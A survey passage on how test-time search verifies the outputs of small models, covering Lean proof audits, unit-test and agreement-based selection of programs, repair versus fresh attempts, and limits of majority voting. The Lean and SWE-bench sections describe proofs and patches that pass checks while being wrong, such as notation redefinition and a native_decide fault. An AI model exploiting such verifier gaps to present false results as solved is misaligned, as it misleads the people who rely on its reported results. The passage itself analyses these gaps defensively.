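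The comparison with a trusted copy is necessary because a proof file can redefine the notation in its own theorem. A forum user demonstrated this by redefining Lean's square root symbol to return its input unchanged, then "proving" that the square root of 2 is 2. The theorem used no axioms, so it would have passed an axiom check. SafeVerify rejected it because its meaning differed from that of the required statement. A newer tool from the Lean community, comparator, also checks submissions against a conservative list of axioms and disallows native_decide.

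The axiom check can fail too. In Lean 4.19, a separate fault made "#print axioms" report no axioms for some incomplete proofs. Compiling those files still produced an error, so a program that ran both checks would have rejected them.

Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (September 2026) describes a more recent fault. The security company found a calculation for which Lean's ordinary evaluator and its compiled code gave different answers. Combining the two answers produced a contradiction, which yielded a very short "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem. The kernel was again not at fault, and the axiom list showed that the proof relied on native_decide. Lean's developers merged the first repair about three hours after the report and finished the rest within five days. An audit with the strict trusted base would have rejected the proof before the repair. Trail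 of Bits also recommends developing independent versions of the kernel, since running the same kernel twice would repeat any mistake in it.

For test-time search, Lean is close to a perfect verifier if an automatic audit checks each accepted proof and a person has confirmed the statement. Without the audit, the error can be large. DeepSeek's small model appeared to solve 44 PutnamBench problems but had solved only 25. Confirming the statement takes human judgement, but only once per theorem, however many attempts the model makes.

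## Small code models with unit tests and execution feedback

Few programs come with a formal specification, so a search over programs usually relies on running them. Execution provides four kinds of evidence, which play different roles.

| Signal | Source | Role in the search |
|---|---|---|
| Given tests | The task, often as examples in its description | Reject or rank programs |
| Hidden tests | The benchmark | None, because they only grade the returned program |
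| Generated tests | A language model | Reject or rank programs, although the tests may be wrong |
| Execution feedback | A failed run, such as an error message or an unexpected output | Help the model repair its program |

Many papers call given tests "public" and hidden tests "private". *S\** (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2025) reports an average of 2 public and 202 private tests per problem in CodeContests, so a search can use only about one percent of the tests that determine its score.

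If a search keeps sampling programs until one passes the hidden tests, its success rate measures coverage rather than selection, because a user without those tests could not tell when to stop. For example, *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (Verma, 2026) reports "pass@1" after up to eight retries, but each retry happens only if the previous program failed the grading tests. These results therefore measure coverage, though they can still show which of two methods produces correct programs more often.

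### A wrong program that passes its tests

Suppose the task is to return the second-largest distinct value in a list, and a small model writes the function below. The last three lines are the given tests.

```
def second_largest(xs):
    return sorted(xs)[-2]

assert second_largest([1, 2, 3]) == 2
assert second_largest([10, 4, 7]) == 7
assert second_largest([-1, -5]) == -5
```

All three tests pass. The function sorts the list and takes the second value from the end, which is correct as long as the largest value appears only once. For the input [5, 5, 3], it returns 5 instead of 3. Removing duplicates before sorting, with `sorted(set(xs))`, fixes the mistake.

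More tests help only if some of them repeat the largest value. The largest value repeats in about one in 400 lists of five whole numbers drawn at random from 1 to 1,000. A hundred such tests would miss the mistake 78 percent of the time.

### Scoring programs and tests by agreement

A model can write extra tests itself, but then both the programs and the tests may be wrong. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *CodeT*, proposed scoring them against each other:

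1. The model writes many programs, typically 100. It also writes tests, each with an input and an expected output.
2. Every program runs on every test.
3. Programs that pass exactly the same tests form a group.
4. Each group's score is the number of programs in it multiplied by the number of tests they pass.
5. CodeT returns any program from the group with the highest score.

Suppose a model writes ten programs for the second-largest task, and only five of them remove duplicates. It also writes ten tests, two of which repeat the largest value. If all the expected outputs are right, the correct group scores 5 × 10 = 50 and the wrong group 5 × 8 = 40. If the expected outputs in those two tests don't account for the word "distinct", the scores are reversed and CodeT returns a wrong program. A common mistake can also win when every test is right, since six wrong programs would outscore four correct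 ones by 48 to 40.

CodeT relies on wrong programs rarely agreeing by chance. This can fail when a model misreads the task, because it may generate many programs with the same mistake and tests that support them. In one HumanEval exercise, the sorting order depended on the sum of the first and last values in a list. Three programs generated by OpenAI's code-cushman-001 computed this sum correctly and passed 158 generated tests. Four others summed the whole list instead and passed 138. CodeT scores each group by multiplying the number of programs by the number of tests they pass, so the wrong group won by 552 to 474.

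Counting programs can also help select a correct answer when an incorrect one passes more tests. In another exercise, a group of 30 programs with a boundary error passed 226 tests, while a group of 61 correct programs passed 218. The correct group still ranked higher because it contained more programs.

CodeT failed to select a correct program on 53 of the 164 HumanEval problems even though code-cushman-001 had generated one. Chen and colleagues attribute about four fifths of these failures to the model not understanding the description, and the rest to issues such as ambiguous wording and missing edge cases.

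The only small generator in the CodeT experiments was InCoder, with 6.7 billion parameters. On MBPP, a randomly chosen InCoder program was correct 21.3 percent of the time. CodeT raised accuracy to 34.4 percent with InCoder's own tests and to 50.3 percent with tests from the stronger code-davinci-002. Coverage at 100 attempts was 66.2 percent, so the better tests halved the gap between accuracy and coverage without changing the generator. On HumanEval, switching to tests from code-davinci-002 raised accuracy only from 20.6 to 26.8 percent, with coverage at 47.5 percent.

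### More tests and better tests

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Scaling of Unit Tests for Code Reward Modeling*, returned the program that passed the most generated tests. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model, CodeRM-8B, to write the tests. They generated its training examples with Llama-3.1-70B and kept only tests that a known correct solution passed and that caught wrong programs.

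The table shows the percentage of problems for which each method chose a correct program from 100 attempts by Llama3-8B. LiveCodeBench is a regularly updated collection of programming problems, which helps researchers avoid testing a model on problems it saw in training.

| Selection method | HumanEval+ | MBPP+ | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 53.6 | 49.2 | 12.0 |
| 8B reward model | 62.2 | 48.4 | 13.1 |
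| CodeT, tests by Llama-3.1-70B | 65.3 | 59.2 | 12.6 |
| Most tests passed, tests by Llama-3.1-70B | 72.0 | 65.3 | 13.3 |
| Most tests passed, tests by CodeRM-8B | 72.0 | 66.7 | 15.2 |

A small specialised model wrote tests about as useful as those of a model nearly nine times its size, but the gain on LiveCodeBench was only 3.2 points. Accuracy alone isn't enough to tell whether the tests were weak on that benchmark or the generator had produced few correct programs.

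Ma and colleagues also measured how often the tests gave the wrong verdict on HumanEval+. A single test from the untrained Llama3.1-8B rejected 46 percent of correct programs and accepted 14 percent of wrong ones. For a single CodeRM-8B test, the rates were 39 and 11 percent. Combining 100 CodeRM-8B tests cut false rejections to 23 percent but raised false acceptances to 16 percent. This is likely because a program can fail a few of the combined tests and still be accepted, so bad tests reject fewer correct programs, but more wrong programs are accepted.

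More tests make selection reliable only if a test is more likely to correctly reject a wrong program than to wrongly reject a correct one, a condition that Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) formalize in *Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code LLMs*. Let α be the chance that a generated test is wrong, so that a correct program fails it, and let δ be the chance that a test is right and a particular wrong program fails it. Out of K tests, a correct program passes (1 − α)K on average, and the wrong program passes at most (1 − δ)K on average. The correct program therefore passes more tests on average if δ is greater than α.

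If there are N programs, at least one of them is correct, and the tests are independent, then

chance of choosing a wrong program ≤ (N − 1) × exp(−K(δ − α)² / 2)

where δ is the value for the wrong program that is hardest to catch. With 16 programs, α = 10 percent and δ = 30 percent, about 285 tests guarantee an error rate below 5 percent. If δ is only 20 percent, the guarantee takes about 1,140 tests, because halving the difference between δ and α quadruples the number required.

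In the second-largest example, suppose a fifth of the tests repeat the largest value and half of those have the wrong expected output. Then α and δ are both 10 percent. The correct and the wrong program each pass 90 percent of tests on average, so adding tests does not help choose between them. If the model misreads the task in more than half of the tests that repeat the largest value, adding tests makes selecting the wrong program more likely. A low average α across a benchmark can hide individual problems like this.

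Xu and colleagues trained models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters to write both programs and tests. At first, a generated test earned a reward if a reference solution passed it, which lowers α. Later, the test also had to catch a wrong program the model had recently written, which raises δ. Starting with the harder goal gave the small model almost no rewards to learn from.

The table gives percent accuracy on LiveCodeBench, with 32 programs per problem and one generated test per program. Every program ran on the whole pool of tests.

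| Generator | One program | Chosen with its own tests | Chosen with given and own tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, before training | 14.4 | 22.0 | 30.1 |
| 1.5B, after training | 20.6 | 27.5 | 38.9 |
| 7B, before training | 28.6 | 43.0 | 46.2 |
| 7B, after training | 37.0 | 48.8 | 54.8 |

Before training, the 7-billion-parameter model reached 46.0 percent with the given tests alone, so these did better than the model's own tests, which added only 0.2 points on top of them. Generated tests are more valuable when a task has no given tests, but even then they can add little. On TACO, a collection of algorithmic problems, the untrained 1.5-billion-parameter model's own tests raised its accuracy only from 5.6 to 5.8 percent. After training, they raised it from 12.3 to 20.5 percent.

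Xu and colleagues also trained the smaller model separately on writing programs and on writing tests. Training only on programs improved single-attempt accuracy but added little to the gain from selection, while training only on tests did the reverse. For this model, generating and verifying were partly separate skills.

### Inputs that separate two programs

Writing a test requires the model to predict the correct output, which is often where it goes wrong. Li and colleagues avoid this step in their method, S\*. The model first writes 16 programs and revises each up to twice using the given tests. Selection then works as follows:

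1. A language model proposes test inputs without expected outputs.
2. The programs run on these inputs, and those with the same outputs form a group.
3. For each pair of groups, a language model looks at one program from each and proposes inputs on which the two should differ.
4. Both programs run on those inputs, and the model uses the actual outputs to judge which program is better.
5. S\* returns a random program from the group with the most wins.

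For the second-largest task, a useful input would be [5, 5, 3]. The judge then only has to choose between 5 and 3, which is easier than thinking of a revealing input and working out its answer in one step. But a judge that overlooks the word "distinct" will still choose 5.

S\* raised the accuracy of small Qwen2.5-Coder models on LiveCodeBench from 7.0 to 27.6 percent at 1.5 billion parameters, from 18.4 to 42.7 percent at 3 billion and from 29.4 to 54.4 percent at 7 billion. Majority voting, which chose a program from the largest group with matching outputs, reached 11.0, 25.2 and 40.5 percent. The comparison favours S\* because it could write up to 48 programs per problem, including revisions, while voting had 16.

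Little of the gain seems to come from the separating inputs. In a smaller test with 8 programs per problem from the 7-billion-parameter model, choosing at random among programs that passed the given tests gave 42.3 percent accuracy. Adding generated tests or a model's opinion of the code did not change accuracy, while separating inputs raised it to 44.5 percent. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini wrote those inputs and judged the results, so this gain does not show what a small model could do alone.

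On CodeContests, S\* raised the same generator's accuracy from 1.8 to 10.9 percent. A perfect selector would have reached only 12.1 percent, which is about two more of the 165 problems. In nearly all the remaining failures, the generator had produced no correct program to select, so the generator limited accuracy.

Finding inputs on which programs produce different outputs doesn't require a language model. *Code Generation by Differential Test Time Scaling* describes a method that uses fuzzing, in which a tool automatically generates inputs and looks for ones that reach new parts of the code. The method then groups programs by their behaviour. This avoids extra model calls, but different outputs show only that two programs disagree, so a further rule is needed to determine which is right.

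Agreement can also filter the tests. *Consistency Meets Verification* (2026) adapts CodeT's scoring to discard generated tests that appear invalid. This may also discard a correct but unusual test if few programs pass it because they share a mistake.

### Repairing a program or starting again

As with Lean proofs, a search can repair a failed program or start again, and a fair comparison gives both methods the same budget. Olausson, Inala and colleagues (2023), in *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?*, counted every program each method generated and found that repair often did no better than fresh attempts, particularly with small budgets. Repair improved when a stronger model explained the mistake, which suggests that the weaker models had trouble diagnosing their own errors. The smallest model tested had 13 billion parameters.

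Verma ran the comparison on small Qwen2.5-Coder models, using 378 MBPP+ exercises. Each method had up to eight retries after a failed first attempt. The table shows coverage in percent and, in brackets, the number of tokens the model generated.

| Information given for each retry | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The task only | 74.9 (63,000) | 77.8 (76,000) | 82.0 (49,000) |
| Failed program and a notice that it was wrong | 68.8 (90,000) | 70.9 (89,000) | 80.2 (59,000) |
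| Failed program and test output | 68.8 (129,000) | 73.5 (84,000) | 81.0 (55,000) |
| Failed program, test output and a request to diagnose the fault first | 68.8 (345,000) | 74.3 (284,000) | 82.8 (122,000) |

The 1.5-billion-parameter model solved 56.6 percent of the exercises on its first attempt. Repair using test output raised that figure by 12.2 points, while eight fresh attempts raised it by 18.3 points and used half as many output tokens. At 7 billion parameters, the small differences between fresh attempts and repair were not statistically significant.

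Verma attributes the drop in scores to models staying too close to their failed programs. Between 33 and 68 percent of repairs were nearly identical to the previous attempt, compared with 2 to 14 percent of fresh attempts. The drop was largest for models with the worst first attempts. Showing DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B its failed program lowered its score by 13.8 points, compared with 4.5 points for the 6.7-billion-parameter version.

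Fresh attempts may do well on these exercises because many are easy. *Falsification, Not Exposure* (İşcan, 2026) tested harder cases with three models of 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters. It used 290 model-exercise pairs for which eight earlier programs had all failed the given tests. Each method then had four more attempts, and succeeded only if a single program passed both the given tests and a hidden set.

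Fresh attempts succeeded on 26 of the 290 pairs. Repair succeeded on 8 when the model saw only its failed code, and on 11 when the prompt also gave generic advice. When the prompt replaced that advice with up to six failed tests and their expected outputs, repair succeeded on 26. The test details therefore made up for the harm of showing the failed code, but repair still had no overall advantage over fresh attempts. Verma found no measurable benefit from such details, perhaps because the exercises and the form of the feedback differed.

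Larger models seem to use feedback better. In *How Many Tries Does It Take?*, Arimbur (2026) allowed up to five programs per HumanEval exercise, stopping when one passed the tests used for grading. Llama 3.1 8B solved 76.8 percent of exercises by repairing failed programs with feedback and 79.9 percent with fresh attempts, a difference of five exercises. Llama 3.3 70B solved 93.3 percent with repair and 90.9 percent with fresh attempts, and repair used less than half as many tokens. The repair runs used temperature zero and the fresh attempts used 0.8, so feedback was not the only difference.

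Repair also depends on how much the error reveals about the fault. Across Arimbur's seven models, about 77 percent of repairs succeeded when the program used an undefined name, compared with 45 percent when it ran but gave a wrong answer. An undefined-name error identifies the faulty word, whereas a failed test on [5, 5, 3] shows only that the program returned 5 instead of 3, and the model still has to work out why.

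This may be why repair worked better in Lean, whose error messages are more specific. Several of the Lean provers had also trained on repairs. For small code models without such training, fresh attempts are the better default. Mixing fresh attempts with repair may do better still, but any comparison has to count all the programs generated. *What Makes Large Language Models Reason in (Multi-Turn) Code Generation?* (2024) fixed the total at 100 programs, of which the search could submit ten, and found that chains longer than three turns were not the best use of that budget. That result came from the much larger Llama 3.1 70B.

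### Tests for whole software projects

Real software projects usually have more tests than a programming exercise, but those tests may run little of the code that a repair changes. SWE-bench takes its tests from the change that originally fixed each bug. In an example from *Probe to Generate* (2026), the tests for an issue in the web framework Django check the output of escape(), which makes text safe to display on a web page. The fix also requires a change to urlize(), which processes web addresses in text, but no test runs that part of the code. A repair that changes only escape() therefore passes every test.

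*What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) describes two earlier audits of repairs that passed tests but were wrong. In one, an average of 7.8 percent of passing repairs were wrong across three systems. In the other, 12.75 percent of 251 repairs by a GPT-4 system passed but were wrong. The share of passing repairs that are wrong may be higher for small models, as it was for weaker models on HumanEval and MBPP.

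One remedy is to add the missing tests. *SWE-ABS* (2026) first writes tests for code that a repair affects but the existing tests never run. It then creates plausible wrong repairs that pass the tests and writes new tests to reject them. This resembles the second stage of Xu and colleagues' training, but it uses the reference repair, which would not be available when searching for a repair to a new bug.

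Without a reference repair, language models still struggle to write useful tests for large projects. *XREPOTEST* (2026) evaluated 14 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5, giving each the function to test and little of the surrounding code. On average, 57.4 percent of the generated tests compiled. In Go, Rust and Ruby, the tests caught an average of 3.2 percent of planted bugs, although the Ruby figures are lower bounds. Access to the whole project might improve these results.

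A test that reproduces a bug may still be poor at selecting correct repairs. The usual check is that the test fails on the original code and passes after the reference repair. *SWEPatchTest* (2026), a benchmark from October, instead runs generated tests on several correct and incorrect repairs of the same bug. This can reveal a test that rejects a correct repair because the repair solves the problem differently from the reference.

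## Majority voting and shared errors

Many problems have no proof checker or test suite, but if their answers are short enough to compare, a program can still take a majority vote. The usual argument for trusting the vote goes back to a jury theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose a question has two possible answers and each voter independently picks the right one with probability p. As more voters join, the chance that the majority is right rises towards 100 percent if p is above 50 percent and falls towards zero if p is below 50 percent. At p = 60 percent, a jury of 11 is right about 75 percent of the time and a jury of 101 about 98 percent.

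*Jury Theorems* (Dietrich and Spiekermann, 2021) describes several theorems that conclude that, under suitable conditions, a crowd decides better than one person. Condorcet's theorem is easy to misapply to repeated attempts by a language model, which seem to meet the conditions because the attempts at a given problem are independent.

One mistake is to use the model's average accuracy as p, because p differs from question to question. A model that averages 60 percent might be right 90 percent of the time on half the questions and 30 percent of the time on the other half. If each question has two possible answers, voting approaches 100 percent accuracy on the first half and zero on the second, so overall accuracy falls from 60 to 50 percent. The other mistake is to treat 50 percent as the threshold when there are more than two possible answers, because an answer can then win without a majority.

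### The modal-answer ceiling

As a model makes more attempts at a problem, each answer's share of the votes approaches the probability that the model produces it. The vote therefore settles on the modal answer, the one the model gives most often, whether or not it is right. With enough attempts, voting accuracy on a benchmark equals the share of problems whose modal answer is correct, a limit Bay and Yearick call the modal ceiling.

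Suppose a model solves a problem in 30 percent of its attempts. In one case, the errors are spread over 14 wrong answers, each with a probability of 5 percent. In the other, one natural mistake has a probability of 40 percent, and six other wrong answers have 5 percent each. The table shows the approximate chance that a vote returns the correct answer, with ties broken at random.

| Attempts | Scattered errors | One error at 40% |
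|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 5 | 48% | 34% |
| 25 | 94% | 27% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 12% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | under 0.1% |

Coverage is the same in both versions because it depends only on the 30 percent chance that an attempt is correct. A perfect verifier would do equally well on either, but voting over many attempts nearly always succeeds on the first and nearly always fails on the second. In the second version, five votes still do slightly better than one attempt because they filter out the rare mistakes. The common mistake usually wins only when there are more votes, so a trial with a few attempts can give the wrong impression of how a larger vote will do.

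The speed at which the vote settles depends on the lead of the modal answer. *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) proves a bound that applies to this kind of voting. If there are A possible answers, K votes, and a gap of γ between the probabilities of the two most common answers, then

chance of returning the modal answer ≥ 1 − (A − 1) × exp(−Kγ² / 2)

The bound guarantees 95 percent after about 180 votes for the scattered errors, where γ is 0.25, and after about 990 votes for the common error, where γ is 0.1. The table shows that the bound is cautious, but when two answers are close, halving the gap between them does roughly quadruple the number of votes needed to separate them.

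Voting can find the right answer even when a weak model is usually wrong, if its wrong answers are scattered. In the log of Llama-3.2-1B on MATH-500, coverage was 88 percent and voting reached 45 percent, but Bay and Yearick found that the model was right in more than half of its attempts on only 20 percent of the problems. More than half of the vote's successes therefore came from problems the model usually got wrong, but with different wrong answers. This is a good reason to use voting with a small model when answers are open-ended, but less so with four multiple-choice options, where wrong answers can be spread over only three choices.

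### Accuracy that rises and then falls

Chen, Davis and colleagues (2024), in *Are More LM Calls All You Need?*, showed early on that taking more votes can lower accuracy. They tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on several sets of multiple-choice questions. In one set, AVERITEC, the model had to give each of 500 claims one of four verdicts. As the number of votes grew from 2 to 1,000, accuracy first rose and then fell.

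They attribute this to the benchmark's mix of easy questions, where the model's most common answer is right, and hard ones, where it is wrong. On one easy claim, GPT-3.5 gave the correct verdict 67 percent of the time. On one hard claim, it gave the correct verdict 34 percent of the time and the same wrong verdict 56 percent of the time. Adding votes therefore makes the majority verdict more likely to be right on the easy claim but less likely to be right on the hard one.

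Majority voting can raise accuracy on easy questions faster than it lowers accuracy on hard ones. Suppose every question has two possible answers, and a model is right 85 percent of the time on half the questions and 40 percent of the time on the rest. One attempt gives 62.5 percent accuracy overall. A majority vote over three attempts gives 64.6 percent, over seven gives 63.9, and over 101 gives about 51. The easy questions gain almost all they can within a few votes, while the hard ones keep losing accuracy for much longer because the two answers are closer in probability.

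Chen and colleagues state a theorem about when this happens, but the proof reverses an inequality. As printed, the theorem predicts that accuracy in this example will keep rising, which is impossible because its limit is 50 percent. The formula for the change from each extra pair of votes is correct and agrees with their simulations. Chen and colleagues also suggest using a small sample of questions to estimate the best number of votes. That can improve average accuracy, but it does not correct the answer to any question where the most common answer is wrong.

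### Three meanings of "correlated errors"

Papers often cite correlated errors as the reason voting stops helping. The phrase can mean that problems differ in difficulty, that one model keeps making the same mistake, or that different models make the same mistakes, and each of these affects a vote differently.

Differences in difficulty create a correlation across a benchmark. If a model's first attempt at a randomly chosen problem succeeds, the problem is probably easy, so the second attempt is likely to succeed too. Let r be the correlation between the two results. Then n attempts at each problem are worth only

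effective attempts = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent ones, and this number can never exceed 1/r. Bay and Yearick estimate r at 0.41 to 0.61 for two Llama-3 models on GSM8K and MATH. At r = 0.47, even 10,000 attempts per problem are worth about 2.1.

In Bay and Yearick's analysis, this formula limits how precisely we can estimate a model's average accuracy on a benchmark. Ten thousand attempts at one problem reveal a lot about that problem but almost nothing about the others, so a more precise estimate requires testing more problems. The limit with this r doesn't apply to a vote on one problem, because the difficulty is fixed. The remaining correlation within a problem was only about 0.0007, so 64 attempts are equivalent to about 61 independent ones.

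Even when every attempt is independent, as in the version of the problem with a common error, the vote converges to a wrong answer if the model gives that answer more often than any other. More votes make this result more certain, so it would also be wrong to say that the model had produced "only two effective votes". Only a change in the probabilities of the answers can help, for example from a better model or from a check that removes the common mistake before the vote.

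Shared mistakes matter when the votes come from different models. A second model can outvote the first model's most common wrong answer only if it gives a different answer most often.

### Thirty-two attempts under a time limit

These meanings are easy to confuse in practice, as *Model Capability Dominates* (Nitarach, 2026) illustrates. The paper describes entries to AIMO 3, a competition in which a program has five hours on one graphics processor to solve 50 olympiad-level mathematics problems. One of the models used was OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, a mixture-of-experts model that activates 3.6 billion of its 20 billion parameters at a time.

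With 8 attempts per problem, gpt-oss-20b scored 35, 28 and 30 in three runs, an average of 31. With 32 attempts, it scored 26. Nitarach attributes the drop to the time limit, since more attempts left less time for each one. The single-attempt accuracy listed in the paper fell from 61 to 52 percent. This is a different problem from the modal ceiling, which assumes that attempts stay equally good as their number grows.

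The evidence is limited because there was only one run with 32 attempts and the runs with 8 differed by seven problems. Time per attempt also can't explain all the figures. With only 3 attempts per problem, each attempt should have had the most time, but the listed single-attempt accuracy was 54 percent and the average score was 28.3. The larger gpt-oss-120b averaged 39.3 over 21 runs with 8 attempts. It activates 5.1 billion of its 117 billion parameters, so a better generator with a similar active size helped more than extra votes did.

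Nitarach also tried to make the votes more varied by giving gpt-oss-120b four different prompts, such as one that told it to start with small cases. Three mixtures of prompts scored 38, 40 and 40, which is no clear change from the average of 39.3. The paper explains this by estimating that errors on each problem were already uncorrelated, or even negatively correlated. If v of N votes are correct and p̂ = v/N, its estimate is

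r̂ = [v(v − 1) / (N(N − 1)) − p̂²] / [p̂(1 − p̂)]

This formula gives the same result whatever the votes are. Taking out a factor of p̂ from the numerator gives

p̂ × [(v − 1) / (N − 1) − v / N] = −p̂(1 − p̂) / (N − 1)

and dividing by p̂(1 − p̂) leaves

r̂ = −1 / (N − 1)

The estimate depends only on the number of votes, n, and equals −1/(n − 1). With eight votes, it is −0.143 whether one vote is correct or seven, and with three it is always −0.5. The paper's 19 estimates are all negative and match this formula for values of n between 3 and 16, so they carry no information about correlation.

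The estimate fails because it uses the same votes to calculate both the model's success rate and how often pairs succeed together. Setting aside one correct vote leaves a slightly lower proportion of correct votes among the rest, so the result is always negative. Measuring correlation within a problem requires several separate batches of attempts. Bay and Yearick compared five sessions this way, so their near-zero figure is real evidence. They also cite Nitarach's report for the claim that high-temperature sampling largely removes correlation, but these estimates can't support that claim.

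### Voting on hard science questions

A benchmark average can hide the number of problems whose most common answer is wrong. Bahuguna (2026) counted these problems more directly in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, using GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 four-option questions from GPQA. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B attempted every question at least 64 times, and Bahuguna compared the expected accuracy of a 64-attempt vote with that of a single attempt on each question.

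| Model | Questions on which voting lowered accuracy | One attempt, average | 64 votes, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 56.6% | 34.2% | 36.9% |
| Llama-3-8B | 65.7% | 27.3% | 31.3% |

Voting hurt on most questions but slightly raised the average because the gains were larger than the losses. If a model is right 10 percent of the time and its most common answer is wrong, a large vote lowers accuracy on that question by about 10 points. If it is right 35 percent of the time and the right answer is its most common one, a large vote raises accuracy by about 65 points. In the long run a loss can't exceed 50 points, because an answer that the model gives more than half the time is always its most common. Qwen's largest loss was 47 points and its largest gain was 66.

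The average is therefore the better measure for someone who wants the most correct answers, and here it slightly favours voting. But on the 151 questions that Bahuguna reserved to confirm the result, Qwen averaged 31.8 percent with or without voting. Llama's single-attempt accuracy on the full set is barely above the 25 percent expected from guessing, so many of the questions that voting harmed may be ones it knew little about.

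In principle, a program could vote only on the questions where voting helps. Bahuguna estimates that choosing the best number of votes for every question would raise Qwen's accuracy by 10 to 12 points over a single attempt, and Llama's by 11 to 14. Choosing perfectly requires the answer key, so Bahuguna tested whether signals from the model that take little compute could replace it.

One such gate drew eight attempts and returned their most common answer if at least 75 percent agreed. Otherwise, it voted over 64 attempts. Accuracy was 36.8 percent for Qwen and 31.2 percent for Llama, almost exactly the same as always voting over 64, but the gate needed an average of only 40 attempts for Qwen and 46 for Llama.

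The gate, which stops sampling when six of eight attempts agree, could hardly have improved accuracy, because a vote over 64 attempts will usually return the same answer. To avoid the harm from voting, it would have to return a single random attempt when the most common answer is wrong, but agreement doesn't show whether that answer is wrong. On questions where at least three quarters of all attempts agreed, the most common answer was right 52.5 percent of the time for Qwen and 28.6 percent for Llama.

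Another gate stopped early when the model's average uncertainty per token was low. This didn't help either. Attempts averaged about 600 tokens, only one of which was the answer, so the gate mostly measured uncertainty about the surrounding prose.

Bahuguna then measured confidence from the answer token alone, by comparing the probability of the chosen letter with that of the runner-up. The chosen letter was more than about 22,000 times as likely as the runner-up in 82 percent of Qwen's correct attempts and 76 percent of its wrong ones. But among attempts at the same question, correct ones were not detectably more confident than wrong ones. Voting chooses between answers to the same question, so the overall difference doesn't help it.

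Majority voting over a few attempts can also fail by chance. *When Self-Consistency Hurts* (2026) tested small Qwen and Gemma models with five attempts per problem. In 80 to 90 percent of the cases where voting did harm, the winning answer had at most two votes. More attempts would fix some of these cases, where the model's most likely answer is correct but lost the vote by chance.

Storing the models' parameters in 4 bits each, a common way to fit them on small devices, made the votes less decisive. The winning answer's average share of the votes fell from 42 to 35 percent for Qwen and from 58 to 48 percent for Gemma. This complicates Bay and Yearick's advice to make answers more varied, for example by raising the temperature or changing the prompt. Variety helps only if it reduces the leading wrong answer's share by more than it reduces the correct answer's share. Bay and Yearick propose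 an experiment to test the advice but did not run it.

### Reasoning and confidence-weighted votes

The models in Bahuguna's study have no separate reasoning mode, but many newer small models do. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) tested how reasoning affects majority voting with Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B. Both models can answer with or without first writing a long chain of reasoning, so the comparison keeps the parameters fixed. Each model attempted every problem in five benchmarks eight times, with reasoning on and off.

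Althoubi measured how often wrong answers coincided. If a problem has n wrong attempts and n_a of them give answer a, the chance that two randomly chosen wrong attempts match is

collision = Σ_a n_a(n_a − 1) / (n(n − 1))

If five wrong attempts split three to two between two answers, the collision is 0.4. If all five give the same answer, it is 1. A high value is bad for voting because the wrong votes concentrate on the same answer.

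Reasoning raised the average collision in all ten comparisons, one for each pair of model and benchmark. For Qwen3-8B, it rose from 0.38 to 0.51 on MATH-500 and from 0.65 to 0.77 on GPQA Diamond. This could be because reasoning solves the easier problems and leaves harder ones, on which errors might coincide more anyway, so Althoubi repeated the comparison using only problems with at least two wrong attempts in both modes. Collision still rose in all nine comparisons that had enough problems.

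Reasoning made the remaining errors harder to outvote, but it also left far fewer problems where majority voting was at risk of failing. Averaged over the ten comparisons, the share of problems with fewer than half of the attempts correct fell from 36.9 to 13.6 percent. For Qwen3-8B, it fell from 80 to 17 percent on AIME, but only from 47 to 34 percent on GPQA Diamond.

Althoubi suggests that concentrated errors explain why agreement failed as a signal in Bahuguna's study. Reasoning mode can't be the cause, since neither model in that study had one. Agreement also works much better on some benchmarks than on others. With reasoning off, a correct answer from Qwen3-8B had more agreement than a wrong one about 95 percent of the time on MATH-500, compared with 74 percent on GPQA Diamond.

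Reasoning may be a better use of a fixed amount of computation than voting. On MATH-500, Qwen3-8B was right 94.8 percent of the time in one attempt with reasoning, using an average of about 5,300 tokens. A vote over eight attempts without reasoning was right 89.4 percent of the time and used about 9,600 tokens.

A confidence-weighted vote counts confident attempts more heavily and is meant to let a correct minority win. It works like the weighted vote on the coat problem, but the weights come from the model itself instead of a reward model. Althoubi tested six confidence signals, including the probability of the answer, the length of the attempt and the number of phrases like "maybe", plus a learned combination of all six. Testing these seven weightings on eight sets of results (the two Qwen3 models in both modes and four other models of 7 to 32 billion parameters) and five benchmarks gave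 280 combinations.

None of the 280 beat plain majority voting after a correction for testing so many at once. Without the correction, only five seemed significantly better, fewer than the 14 expected by chance. The weighted vote returned the same answer as the plain one in 98.5 percent of cases. When the two differed, the weighted vote was right 56.3 percent of the time, for an overall gain of only about 0.2 points.

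The experiment is strong evidence against this simple remedy at eight attempts, but it does not cover larger votes or methods that discard low-confidence attempts. It also suggests that a weighting tuned on one model may not suit another, or even the same model in a different mode. In the learned combination for Qwen3-8B, a high answer probability counted in an attempt's favour with reasoning off and against it with reasoning on.

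### Votes across different models

When one model favors a particular mistake, asking other models helps to the extent that their mistakes differ, but they often don't. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared pairs of models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options. If both models were wrong and chose among those options at random, they would agree a third of the time. Actual agreement was substantially higher, reaching 97 percent for two Llama models, one of which was built on the other.

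Models agreed more on their errors when they had the same developer, the same basic design or a similar size. Two small models from one family are therefore a poor choice for a vote. More accurate models also agreed more on their errors, so replacing weak voters with strong ones improves each voter but may make the voters more alike.

A high rate of agreement on errors doesn't by itself show how much shared errors hurt a majority vote, because two good models may rarely be wrong on the same question. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) accounts for this by measuring, among pairs of attempts in which at least one model is wrong, the share in which both give the same wrong answer. Two models that mostly fail on different questions score low even if they always give the same answer to the few questions that both get wrong.

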